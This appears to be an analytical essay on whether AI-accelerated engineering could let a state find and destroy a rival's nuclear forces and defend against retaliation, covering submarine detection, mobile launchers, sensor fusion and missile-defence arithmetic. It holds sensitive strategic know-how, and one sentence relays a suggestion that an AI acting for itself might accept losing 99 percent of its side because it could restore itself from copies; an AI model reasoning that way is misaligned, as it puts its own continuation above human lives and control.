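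An attacker could avoid searching the open ocean by following each submarine from its home port. Attack submarines did this in the Cold War, but they are expensive and navies have few of them. Underwater drones would be much cheaper. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Chinese analysts have discussed using large numbers of them to track American missile submarines passing through narrow waters. Today's drones either run out of power too soon or burn diesel and make too much noise. Better batteries or small nuclear power sources might solve that, and a superhuman designer could help with both. The submarines' owner could still interfere, because the drones would have to wait near its naval bases and a submarine can lead its pursuer past its own side's ships and sensors.

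### Magnetism and the cube law

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field however quietly the submarine moves. Ordinary detectors can pick this up only within a few hundred metres, because the signal fades very quickly. From far enough away, the field of any magnet falls with the cube of distance. If *B*₁ is its strength at 1 kilometre, its strength at *r* kilometres is

$$B(r) = \frac{B_1}{r^3}$$

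Ten times the distance leaves a thousandth of the signal, so a detector needs 1,000 times the sensitivity to reach ten times as far. But each sensor covers a circle, whose area grows with the square of the range. Covering an area *A* takes at least

$$N = \frac{A}{\pi r^2}$$

sensors. The table shows what this means for 5 million square kilometres, ignoring any overlap between circles.

| Range of each sensor | Sensitivity needed | Sensors needed |
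|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 1.6 million |
| 2 km | 8 times | 400,000 |
| 6 km | 216 times | 44,000 |
| 10 km | 1,000 times | 16,000 |

A thousandfold gain in sensitivity therefore cuts the number of sensors a hundredfold. Pimpale says that a superconducting detector developed in China in 2017 could detect submarines from 6 kilometres away. A state with automated factories might be able to cover a large part of an ocean with 44,000 detectors that good, or with 16,000 that were nearly five times as sensitive. It would need far fewer to cover the defended waters where Russia and China keep their submarines, but it would have to place them while exposed to attack by the Russian or Chinese navy.

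However, a magnetic sensor also picks up fields from other sources. Salt water conducts electricity, so waves moving through the earth's field create small magnetic fields, as do electric currents high in the atmosphere. Suppose, for illustration, that a submarine's signal is one nanotesla at 1 kilometre, about a fifty-thousandth of the earth's field, and that natural fluctuations of a tenth of a nanotesla remain after the best filtering. Because the signal weakens with the cube of distance, it falls to the level of this noise at about 2.2 kilometres. A more sensitive detector would measure the noise more precisely but wouldn't reach much further. Covering the area would take more than 300,000 detectors, even if they were perfect.

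To detect a target at 10 kilometres, the attacker would have to reduce the remaining noise another hundredfold. Averaging reduces random noise only by the square root of the number of readings, so a hundredfold reduction takes 10,000 independent readings of a target that keeps moving. Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's removes most atmospheric noise, which reaches both almost equally, but it works less well for wave noise, which varies from place to place. AI might learn to predict much of the wave noise from the wind, the swell and neighbouring sensors. Pruet and colleagues describe a long-standing effort to use AI for this kind of filtering, and note that new superconductors could make sensitive detectors easier to use at sea. The achievable range would depend on how much of the ocean's noise is predictable, which nobody can deduce from a sensor's design.

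Pimpale's most speculative idea is to find submarines by detecting neutrinos, which nuclear reactors emit in huge numbers and no shielding can stop. Because neutrinos pass through almost everything, detectors catch hardly any of them, even when they are as large as Japan's Super-Kamiokande, which contains about 50,000 tonnes of water. A recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos using only 3 kilograms of material, but the detector was about 20 metres from a power station's core. The flow of neutrinos falls with the square of distance, so 20 kilometres from a submarine it would be a million times weaker, even if the submarine's reactor were as powerful as the power station's. Pimpale thinks a quantum effect might allow vastly smaller detectors, but says it is unknown whether this is physically possible.

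### Searching from orbit

Satellites could search a whole ocean for submarines without a rough location to start from. Their radar works at night and through cloud. It can't penetrate the sea, but it can map the surface, where a submarine leaves a faint wake. The wake is clearest when the submarine is fast or shallow, so a crew can avoid detection by going slow and deep. Russian and Chinese submarines in shallow home waters have less room to do this than American ones in the open ocean.

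Laser light can pass through water and reflect off a submarine's hull. Pimpale puts the maximum depth at about 200 metres and says that China is working on reaching 500. Cloud and sea ice block the light. An attacker can wait for good weather, as Pimpale points out, but needs a clear sky over every submarine at once. If five submarines are at sea, and each has a 30 percent chance of a clear sky on any given day, all five are visible on only about one day in 400. Their captains could lower those odds further by heading for cloudy regions or going under the ice.

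The attacker would also need an accurate position at the moment of the attack. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 41 square kilometres. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that this severely limits China, which has only about 600 warheads. Even if every one were that powerful, they would cover half of one percent of the 5 million square kilometres. If the attacker lost contact for an hour, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker would need eight warheads instead of one.

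Pimpale accepts that no single method would expose every submarine, but argues that combining several could make it feasible in the 2030s, since most of the remaining work is in software and data analysis, where AI is strongest. Pimpale thinks a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build the whole surveillance system in two to four years, faster than its rival could redesign its submarines. Manufacturing is by far the least certain part of that estimate, because much of the knowledge needed to mass-produce satellites and sensors is in the heads of people who have done it.

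### A century of undersea research in ten years

In a thought experiment, not a prediction, Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the science would have made a century of progress, putting it about fifty years past where planners expect it to be when the last Columbia-class submarine retires.

Suppose magnetic detectors became twice as sensitive every five years for a century. Twenty doublings would make them about a million times as sensitive, which under the cube law would give them 100 times the range. A detector that now reaches 500 metres would reach 50 kilometres, and about 640 of them would cover the 5 million square kilometres. So the cube law alone would not protect submarines from a rival with a century's design lead. Natural noise would probably limit the range to well short of 50 kilometres, unless the searchers had also learned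 to remove it.

Submarines may improve as well. Tom Stefanick, whose 2025 study both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects submarine hunters and missile submarines to adopt new technology over the next 20 years, with the missile submarines benefiting more. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may well be right if both sides advance together, but argues that AI could put one side many years ahead. They therefore disagree mostly about how large a lead in AI one state could gain and keep.

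If the oceans did become transparent, submarines might be able to hide in lakes instead. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them. But a lake is a much smaller hiding place. Lake Qinghai covers about 4,500 square kilometres, so on Pimpale's figure for depth charges, about 110 large warheads could cover all of it. Lake Superior would take about 2,000.

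### Missiles on trucks

Existing satellites can detect trucks, and a mobile launcher is a very large truck, but keeping track of one is difficult. Pimpale says radar satellites currently pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time, so by the next pass it could be anywhere in an area of up to 1,260 square kilometres. If a satellite passed every minute, the area would be 900 times smaller, at 1.4 square kilometres, but this would take roughly thirty times as many satellites.

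Frequent satellite passes also stop crews from hiding in a shelter when one is due and driving on afterwards. The United States is developing satellites to follow moving vehicles and plans the first launches for 2028. Pimpale concludes that finding launchers is much easier than finding submarines, and that a state could build the necessary satellites without any advantage in AI.

AI would help most with analysing satellite images. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects far more data than its analysts can examine, and anyone can find parade images of Chinese launchers to train a program to recognise them. He adds that a rival might not notice this improvement, because the satellites would look the same. A fleet of new sensors in the ocean would be much harder to hide.

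The defences are mostly cheap. A state could cover remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and lay cloth over it to block cameras. It could also build dummy launchers, choose valleys where mountains block the radar, or jam the satellites. In a war, it could shoot the satellites down. Pimpale thinks a state could put most of these measures in place within months. An attacker could then use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, and the state could respond by sealing the covered roads or running the launchers on electricity.

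Pimpale argues that by this stage the rival has lost much of what made mobile launchers attractive, because it has replaced cheap trucks on ordinary roads with an expensive, fixed network of tunnels. In 1979, President Carter approved a similar plan to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, dropped the plan. Such a network makes the contest one of production again, with the outcome depending on how many shelters one side can build and how many warheads the other can. A better sensor would help the attacker only if it could show which shelters were empty.

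### Combining the evidence

Most optimistic accounts depend on sensor fusion, the combining of data from different kinds of sensor. If each of 16,000 magnetic sensors gave one false alarm a year, there would be about 44 a day, far too many for ships to investigate, and the attacker would not know which to ignore during a strike. But an alarm is much more likely to be real if a satellite has detected a possible wake in the same place within the same hour. AI can compare such records far faster than people can.

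According to Fearon, Geist considers this problem intractable for any computer in a disarming first strike. Part of the difficulty is working out which detections belong to the same object. Suppose sensors detect 20 submarines and decoys, and an hour later detect 20 objects in different places. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the first set to the second. Computers can efficiently find the best match between two sets, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best match across three or more. Each decoy also increases the number of possible matches.

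That does not make the task hopeless in practice. Air defence computers track many aircraft at once with methods that usually find a good match, and a submarine's limited speed rules out most possibilities. Winter-Levy, who shares most of Geist's doubts about a disarming strike, isn't sure he would call the problem intractable.

A lack of information is a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. If a decoy gives off the same signals as a submarine, no computer can tell them apart, however fast. Winter-Levy says a navy could play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the hiders too, for example by controlling underwater drones that adjust their signals to imitate a missile submarine. It thinks any lead could be brief and hard to assess at the time.

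Sensor fusion is useful against simple decoys, however. A drone with a loudspeaker might imitate a submarine's sound, but a nearby magnetic sensor would not detect a large steel hull. To defeat several kinds of sensor at once, a decoy would have to reproduce the sound, magnetism, wake and heat of a submarine, which might cost a large fraction of the price of a real one. Geist's conclusion depends heavily on how cheap a convincing decoy could be, and nobody has published good evidence on that.

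The attacker would also have to locate nearly every target. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines at sea, its chance of finding all ten is only about 60 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, it needs about a 99 percent chance for each. These figures assume that the searches succeed or fail independently, but one unsuspected hiding method could conceal several submarines at once.

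### Minutes of warning

Even a perfect map of the rival's weapons would be useless if the rival fired them before the attack arrived, a response called launch on warning. Satellites detect the heat of the attacker's rockets, radars confirm that missiles are coming, leaders decide what to do, and crews launch. They have about 30 minutes if the attacking missiles are launched from silos and fly between the United States and Russia or China.

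According to Pimpale, all three countries have warning systems and allow for such a launch, but might not carry it out. An American official said in 1997 that US policy was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. In 2024, Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable warning of a massive attack from air and space.

An attacker can greatly shorten the time by firing from submarines near the coast, whose missiles can reach even inland targets in about ten minutes. In a 2006 article, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press used this to argue that the United States could destroy Russia's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. By Pimpale's account, they identified 799 targets and calculated that attacking them would take 2,890 warheads. They expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond, by which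 time most of Russia's nuclear weapons would be gone.

Pimpale thinks that Lieber and Press made several optimistic assumptions in their 2006 article, and points out that Russia's defences were in much worse shape then than they are now. Still, the article shows that scholars took a disarming strike seriously years before the current race to build advanced AI. It also shows that beating launch on warning takes little new technology, and Pimpale calls this the part of a first strike that depends least on AI. In 2017, Lieber and Press argued more broadly that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were making submarines easier to hunt.

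AI could help an attacker by hacking the systems that warn leaders or carry their orders. Fearon replies that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Fearon also argues that a state could protect its orders with codes printed on paper. Some forces could retaliate without a new order. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has a system called Perimeter, which can pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker if nobody can reach the country's leaders.

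Better sensors could make war more likely even if no state used them for a first strike. A state that no longer trusted its submarines to survive would have more reason to launch its missiles at the first warning, and warnings can be false. In 1980, President Carter's national security adviser received a call in the night reporting that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned from a second call that it was a mistake. Goldstein and Salib add that frightened states might let more officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically.

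### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A navy can practise part of a disarming strike in peacetime by tracking a rival's submarines for years without attacking them. It can check its results against satellite photographs. If the rival owns twelve missile submarines and the photographs show eight in port, the navy should be tracking four at sea. An attacker could therefore be far more confident about finding submarines than about most other parts of the strike.

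An attacker could not practise destroying all of a rival's submarines, silos, launchers and bombers within minutes while the rival was trying to fire back. That is why Fearon thinks no state could be confident of success. Small risks add up quickly over many steps. If 1,000 steps must all succeed, and each has a 99.9 percent chance, the whole operation has a 37 percent chance. Planners can improve those odds by sending two weapons to each target, but not if both weapons share a flaw that no test has revealed.

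Lalwani imagines advisers telling a US president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe them, and even a president who did might not risk American cities on an attack that nobody had ever tried. Fearon also considers a premeditated strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack, because even a modest improvement in the chance of disarming the enemy would then make striking first more tempting.

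How many surviving weapons an attacker would tolerate is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics who study deterrence think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve nothing worth having, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI acting for itself might accept losing 99 percent of its own side, since it could restore itself from copies.

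That essay argues that a large technological lead might make it possible to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a strike, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk. It also argues that the United States would probably fail to overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Small nuclear powers would be much more vulnerable, since they have fewer warheads and ways to deliver them.

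Pimpale's plan relies on missile defence to stop whatever the first strike misses, so the attacker does not have to find every submarine and mobile missile. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one submarine could leave the attacker with that many warheads to shoot down.

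## Could missile defence become nearly perfect?

The United States has spent about $400 billion over more than 65 years trying to shoot down ballistic missiles, which coast most of the way to their targets after their engines burn out. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), nobody has yet shown that any of the resulting systems would work against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The study group, which included physicists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, expected American defences to remain weak for the next 15 years even against a North Korean attack with at most ten missiles.

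A single missed submarine could launch a bigger salvo than that. However, the group did not consider superhuman engineers. Such engineers might solve some of the problems it describes, but others come from geometry or the rival's choices.

### Three chances to shoot down a missile

A missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The defender can try to stop it in three phases.

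| Phase | Duration | Advantage for the defender | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Bright, fragile target with all its warheads on board | Few interceptors are close enough |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Time for more than one shot | Decoys fly exactly like warheads |
| Terminal, after re-entering the air | Less than a minute | Air slows light decoys | Each battery protects a small area |

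In the boost phase, satellites need 30 to 45 seconds to detect a launch with confidence, and computers need another 15 to 20 to work out where the missile is going. That leaves about two minutes to reach a missile with solid fuel, which burns faster than liquid fuel. The American Physical Society found that if North Korea launched such a missile from the north of the country, there would be no safe position from which even a fast interceptor on a ship or drone could catch it in time to protect Boston. Russia and China can launch from much further inland.

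Once a missile's engines stop, interceptors from a single base can protect most of a continent. But space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. A missile can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside another one. The interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small spacecraft that destroys the warhead by colliding with it. Every object appears to its sensors as a point of light until a few seconds before impact.

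Air resistance strips the balloons away in the terminal phase, but the defender then has almost no time to act. In the 1960s, the United States developed Sprint, an interceptor that reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Even so, a large city might have needed several Sprint batteries. The Army's current terminal system, THAAD, can protect an area about the size of a military base against shorter-range missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists eight THAAD batteries.

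### The arithmetic of leakage

The 44 interceptors that protect the American mainland from intercontinental missiles are based in Alaska and California and work in the midcourse phase. They have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, a success rate of 55 percent.

Suppose a rival launches *W* warheads, the defender fires *n* interceptors at each, and every shot has an independent chance *p* of success. The average number of warheads that get through is

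$$L = W(1-p)^n$$

With 500 warheads and a 55 percent success rate, one shot at each lets 225 through. Four shots at each leave about 4 percent, or 20 warheads. The chance that none gets through is

$$P_0 = \left[1-(1-p)^n\right]^W$$

For a 90 percent chance of stopping all 500, the defender needs 11 shots at each, or 5,500 interceptors. That is 125 times the present American stock. At the current price of about $70 million each, they would cost $385 billion.

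| Success rate per shot | Warheads leaked after four shots at each of 500 | Shots per warhead for a 90% chance of no leaks | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 5,500 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 99% | almost none | 2 | 1,000 |

A better designer could probably improve the success rate. The current kill vehicles date from the 1990s and depend heavily on software. Raising the rate from 55 to 90 percent would reduce the number of interceptors needed by almost two thirds.

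The defender could also save interceptors by firing four at each warhead, checking which ones survived, and firing seven more at each of those. On average, that takes about 2,140 interceptors instead of 5,500 for the same protection. But the United States has never tested its system this way, and the system's sensors might not be able to confirm that a warhead was destroyed. Here too, faster and better analysis of sensor data would help.

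Twenty tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Eleven hits out of 20 would be unsurprising at any true rate from about 32 to 77 percent. Over that range, if four shots were fired at each of 500 warheads, anywhere from about one warhead to more than 100 would get through.

The tests were also easier than a war would be. In every successful one, the testers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. They used decoys that were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and gave the interceptor information in advance about which object to look for. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been so few.

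### When every shot fails for the same reason

President Trump said in 2017 that American interceptors would work 97 percent of the time. According to Pimpale, that figure came from assuming several independent shots at each warhead. But if a decoy fools the sensor on one kill vehicle, it will probably fool the identical sensors on all the others.

Let *d* be the chance that some trick or hidden flaw defeats the whole system. The chance of stopping everything becomes

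$$P_0 = (1-d)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]^W$$

If *d* is 10 percent, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of complete success above 90 percent. With 11 shots at each of 500 warheads, the chance is about 83 percent. A shared failure could also let through all 500 warheads, whereas a failure in the simple calculation might let through only one or two.

Building more interceptors does not reduce *d*. Tests can reduce it, but only if they use decoys like the rival's, and the rival keeps its decoys secret. A nuclear explosion in space could also defeat many shots at once. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the large tracking radars would work very poorly through it.

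A defender who knows there are decoys but can't tell them from warheads has to shoot at everything. If each of the 500 warheads travels with ten convincing balloons, the defender faces 5,500 objects. Eleven shots at each would take 60,500 kill vehicles.

Better sensors might distinguish some of these objects, because a heavy warhead cools more slowly than an empty balloon and may spin differently. But the rival can alter the temperature, shape and motion of both. A designer would do better to combine several kinds of sensor, as in the search for submarines. That could make *d* much smaller, but the designer would have no good way to measure how small.

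### Why interceptors in orbit need so many spares

Missiles release balloons only after their engines stop, so a defender could avoid most of the decoy problem by hitting them in the boost phase. Interceptors in orbit could do this without a base near the launch site. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to an Air Force programme that began in 1961. The best-known version, Brilliant Pebbles, originally called for 10,000 interceptors, and the government cancelled it in 1993.

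An interceptor in low orbit circles the earth about every 90 minutes, so it can't stay over a missile base. The American Physical Society assumed that it could reach a liquid-fuelled missile roughly 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6 percent of the earth's surface, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away to help. The group estimated how many interceptors a state would need to keep at least one within reach of every missile in a North Korean salvo.

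| Missiles launched together | Liquid fuel, automatic firing | Liquid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | Solid fuel, automatic firing | Solid fuel, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number needed is roughly proportional to

$$N \propto \frac{m}{r^2}$$

where *m* is the number of missiles launched together and *r* is how far an interceptor can travel in time. Against a liquid-fuelled missile, the interceptor has about 220 seconds of flight, and against a solid-fuelled one about 120. Since it spends part of that time accelerating, its reach falls by about half, and the state needs four times as many interceptors.

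A faster interceptor could reach farther, but it would need much more fuel. With a typical exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a rocket must weigh 3.8 times as much fuelled as empty to gain 4 kilometres a second, and 14 times as much to gain 8. Doubling the speed would at best cut the number of interceptors to a quarter while making each one nearly four times as heavy, so the total weight in orbit would hardly change. Lighter kill vehicles would help more, because every kilogram saved also saves several kilograms of fuel.

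AI could help most by making the decision to fire. Against ten solid-fuelled missiles, cutting the decision time from 30 seconds to almost nothing reduces the number of interceptors needed from 36,000 to 16,000. But the system could mistake a space launch for an attack and shoot down another country's rocket. The rival could also offset the time saved by using faster-burning engines. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers designed some missiles to finish burning before they left the atmosphere.

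### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale starts from 10,000 interceptors per missile, so stopping a salvo of ten from the same place would take 100,000. This is more cautious than the American Physical Society's figures, which imply that 100,000 could stop about 60 solid-fuelled missiles launched together if the interceptors were fired automatically. But the Society assumed that no interceptor failed and considered launches only from North Korea, whereas a submarine could fire from almost anywhere.

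Submarines can also fire faster than Pimpale assumes, which is about a minute between missiles. A Soviet submarine fired 16 in less than four minutes in 1991. The American Physical Society estimates that fresh interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into a gap. Most of a fast salvo would therefore meet only the interceptors already overhead.

Still, 100,000 interceptors is a reasonable number for catching what a first strike misses. The price is much harder to believe. Pimpale puts the constellation at about $20 billion, half to build it and half to launch it. This assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne, that reusable rockets cut launch costs to $100 a kilogram, and that AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to about $100,000. At today's launch price of about $1,600 a kilogram, launching them would cost $160 billion.

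Cheaper rockets would remove only part of the cost of missile defence. Older designs had between 1,300 and 2,000 interceptors and would have cost $264 billion to $831 billion over 20 years, according to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Launches accounted for $116 billion to $335 billion of that, so even with free launches the designs would have cost roughly $150 billion to $500 billion.

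The case for much cheaper hardware rests on how rocket companies spend their money. AI Frontiers found in the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace that research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so rockets would become two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of production and parts. It may be able to do this for some parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its materials cost a few thousand.

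Even at Pimpale's price of $200,000 per interceptor in orbit, countering one more missile would cost far more than the missile itself. The American Physical Society puts the cost of the missile at about $20 million, and estimates that matching it with orbital interceptors would cost the defender about 1,000 times as much. At Pimpale's price, adding 10,000 interceptors to match it would cost $2 billion, or 100 times as much as the missile. Adding 1,600, the Society's figure, would cost $320 million, or 16 times as much.

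A successful first strike would narrow the gap. If it destroyed nine missiles in ten on the ground, the rival would have to buy ten, for $200 million, to launch one. Submarine-based missiles also cost far more than $20 million each, counting the submarine. So a defender that began the war with a devastating surprise attack might come close to breaking even, but not one that faced an intact arsenal. Pimpale agrees that defence against such an arsenal is implausible.

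### What Golden Dome has shown so far

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence with interceptors in orbit, which he soon named Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion, and the Pentagon now estimates about $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a system meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

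CBO's version has 7,800 satellites, which could stop about ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists the other layers, which include three ground sites with 60 interceptors each. The orbital layer accounts for about $730 billion of the $1.2 trillion total, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). CBO warned that the system "would not be impenetrable", particularly if a major power launched a large attack.

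The government has published few details, so CBO had to assume a design, which it called "one illustrative approach" (quoted in Hussein, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress that outsiders simply multiply the cost of an old system (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). But he also said that orbital interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

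CBO's figures imply a cost per satellite more than 100 times Pimpale's. If satellites in low orbits last about five years, keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years takes about 31,000. On CBO's figures, that works out to roughly $23 million each, compared with Pimpale's $200,000. The 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles was about $1 million each in today's money, excluding launch, but nobody ever built them. Guetlein may be right that CBO's figure is too high, but it would have to be about 100 times too high for Pimpale's to be right.

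The programme is still at an early stage. In April 2026, the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies for prototype interceptors, and *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reported successful ground tests that August. But the Pentagon later dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the competition, reportedly because they had failed its first stage, which tested components such as engines and basic software. Interfax-Ukraine, citing Bloomberg, says that Lockheed Martin, Anduril and others are still competing. SpaceX builds the cheap rockets that Pimpale's estimate depends on, so its removal suggests that a company can be very good at launching satellites cheaply and still struggle to turn them into weapons.

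China may be further ahead in testing. In late October 2026, it fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile in flight, according to Reuters sources quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*. Nobody outside China has been able to confirm whether it hit. A state that hopes for a long design lead in this technology would start roughly level with its main rival.

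### Lasers

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so a laser could fire at a missile a thousand kilometres away without chasing it. But the beam has to stay on the same spot long enough to burn through. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a three-megawatt laser could disable a liquid-fuelled missile from 600 kilometres in 5 to 20 seconds, or a tougher solid-fuelled one from 300 kilometres. The most powerful solid-state laser Pimpale cites, built by Lockheed Martin in 2023, produces a tenth of that power.

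A beam spreads as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. To disable a solid-fuelled missile from 1,200 kilometres instead of 300, a laser would need either 16 times the power (48 megawatts) or a focusing mirror four times as wide. A superhuman designer could probably make larger and lighter mirrors, but could not stop the beam from spreading.

Heat also limits lasers. A laser that turns 30 percent of its electricity into light produces seven megawatts of waste heat for every three megawatts of beam, and in space it can lose that heat only by radiating it away. Chemical lasers reached megawatt power in the late 1970s by carrying the heat off in exhaust gas, but they soon use up their fuel. The American Physical Society reports wide agreement that no laser will be able to destroy intercontinental missiles in the boost phase within 15 years.

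Pimpale expects lasers to be more useful for identifying decoys. A short pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object the other way. The same push would change a one-kilogram balloon's speed 300 times as much as a 300-kilogram warhead's. A warhead hidden inside a balloon would be harder to identify, because the pulse would hit the balloon first.

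Identifying decoys is probably the best opportunity for a better designer, since extra interceptors can't fix a failure they all share. To pass a test that distinguishes objects by mass, a decoy would need to be about as heavy as a warhead, and a missile could carry only a few of those. The Pentagon was developing drone-mounted lasers to identify decoys, but requested no money for them in its 2022 budget.

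### The missile exchanges between Iran and Israel

Aschenbrenner's figure of 99 percent for Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 overstates how well the defence worked against ballistic missiles. About 200 of the 320 or so weapons were slow drones and cruise missiles, which either failed or were shot down. The other 120 or so were ballistic missiles, and roughly half of those failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed far from them. The American Physical Society concludes that the defenders, who had advance warning from Iran, intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles that reached them.

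Iran gave much less warning on 1 October 2024, when it fired about 180 to 200 ballistic missiles. Satellite photographs showed around 30 impacts at one Israeli air base, Nevatim. Israel may have chosen not to intercept some of these missiles, because it tries to save interceptors for those that threaten people or important equipment.

In June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel during a twelve-day war. Israeli officials claimed to have intercepted about 86 percent. American forces helped and, according to press accounts, used between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, a substantial share of the American stock. At the time, they expected to receive only about a dozen new ones a year, so they had used at least eight years' deliveries.

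These exchanges show that soldiers can repeatedly shoot down ballistic missiles in a real war. But Israel's Iron Dome did more to inspire Golden Dome. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) notes that President Trump was impressed by how well Iron Dome stopped rockets and drones of much shorter range.

None of these success rates carries over directly to a nuclear attack. Iran's missiles flew about 1,000 kilometres at around 3 kilometres a second, while intercontinental warheads fly ten times as far at more than 7 kilometres a second. Most of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light balloons are useless as decoys. The defenders also had a small country to protect. Above all, they could let some missiles through. Ten conventional warheads did little damage to Israel's air bases in April 2024, but ten nuclear warheads could have destroyed the country's main cities. A defence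 with an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead has only about an 11 percent chance of stopping all ten.

### Ways around the defence

A rival facing a much better missile defence could build more warheads. If it went from 500 to 1,000, a defender that wanted a 90 percent chance of stopping them all would need 12 shots at each warhead instead of 11, and so 12,000 interceptors instead of 5,500. China already appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos, and the American Physical Society thinks the growth of American defences gives China a reason to do so.

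Weapons that manoeuvre are harder to intercept. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides into space on an ordinary missile, then changes course as it glides through the upper atmosphere, so midcourse interceptors can't be aimed using a predicted path. But gliders are heavy, so Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three Avangard gliders, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Gliders are also as vulnerable as any other warhead during the boost phase, so orbital interceptors would be a good defence against them.

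The rival could attack the orbital interceptors first, because anyone can track them. Of the 100,000, it would only have to destroy enough of those due to pass overhead during its launch. Pimpale answers that few of the rival's anti-satellite weapons would survive a successful first strike. This may be right, but the defence would then depend on yet another part of that strike going well.

Other weapons avoid most missile defences. A warhead that enters orbit before descending can approach from an unexpected direction. Ships near the coast can launch short-range missiles, which arrive quickly and fly too low for midcourse interceptors. Russia is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. An attacker could also smuggle a bomb into a harbour.

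Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of these threats, because nobody outside Russia has verified its performance and it can attack only coastal targets. A defender could place sonar around its ports and destroy the drone with torpedoes. Pimpale also discusses bombs that a state would explode on its own soil to spread fallout to its enemy, but doubts that they would work well between countries as far apart as the United States and China.

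Even if a defender can counter each threat separately, it has to counter all of them, and the defences have so little in common that sonar in a port, for example, is useless against a glider.

### Outbuilding the attack

The best reply is that cheap interceptors could be so numerous that most of these problems would no longer matter. Pimpale thinks that AI could cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and that each interceptor could carry dozens of small kill vehicles. The Pentagon once studied kill vehicles as light as 10 pounds.

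Pimpale believes that such a defence could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. At the present success rate, a 90 percent chance of stopping them all would require 3,520 kill vehicles. With 20 on each rocket, the defence would need 176 rockets, costing about $530 million at Pimpale's price. If each warhead came with ten balloons, shooting at every balloon and warhead would take about 1,940 rockets and cost $5.8 billion. A silo now costs about $21 million, so the silos would cost more than the rockets unless several rockets could share one.

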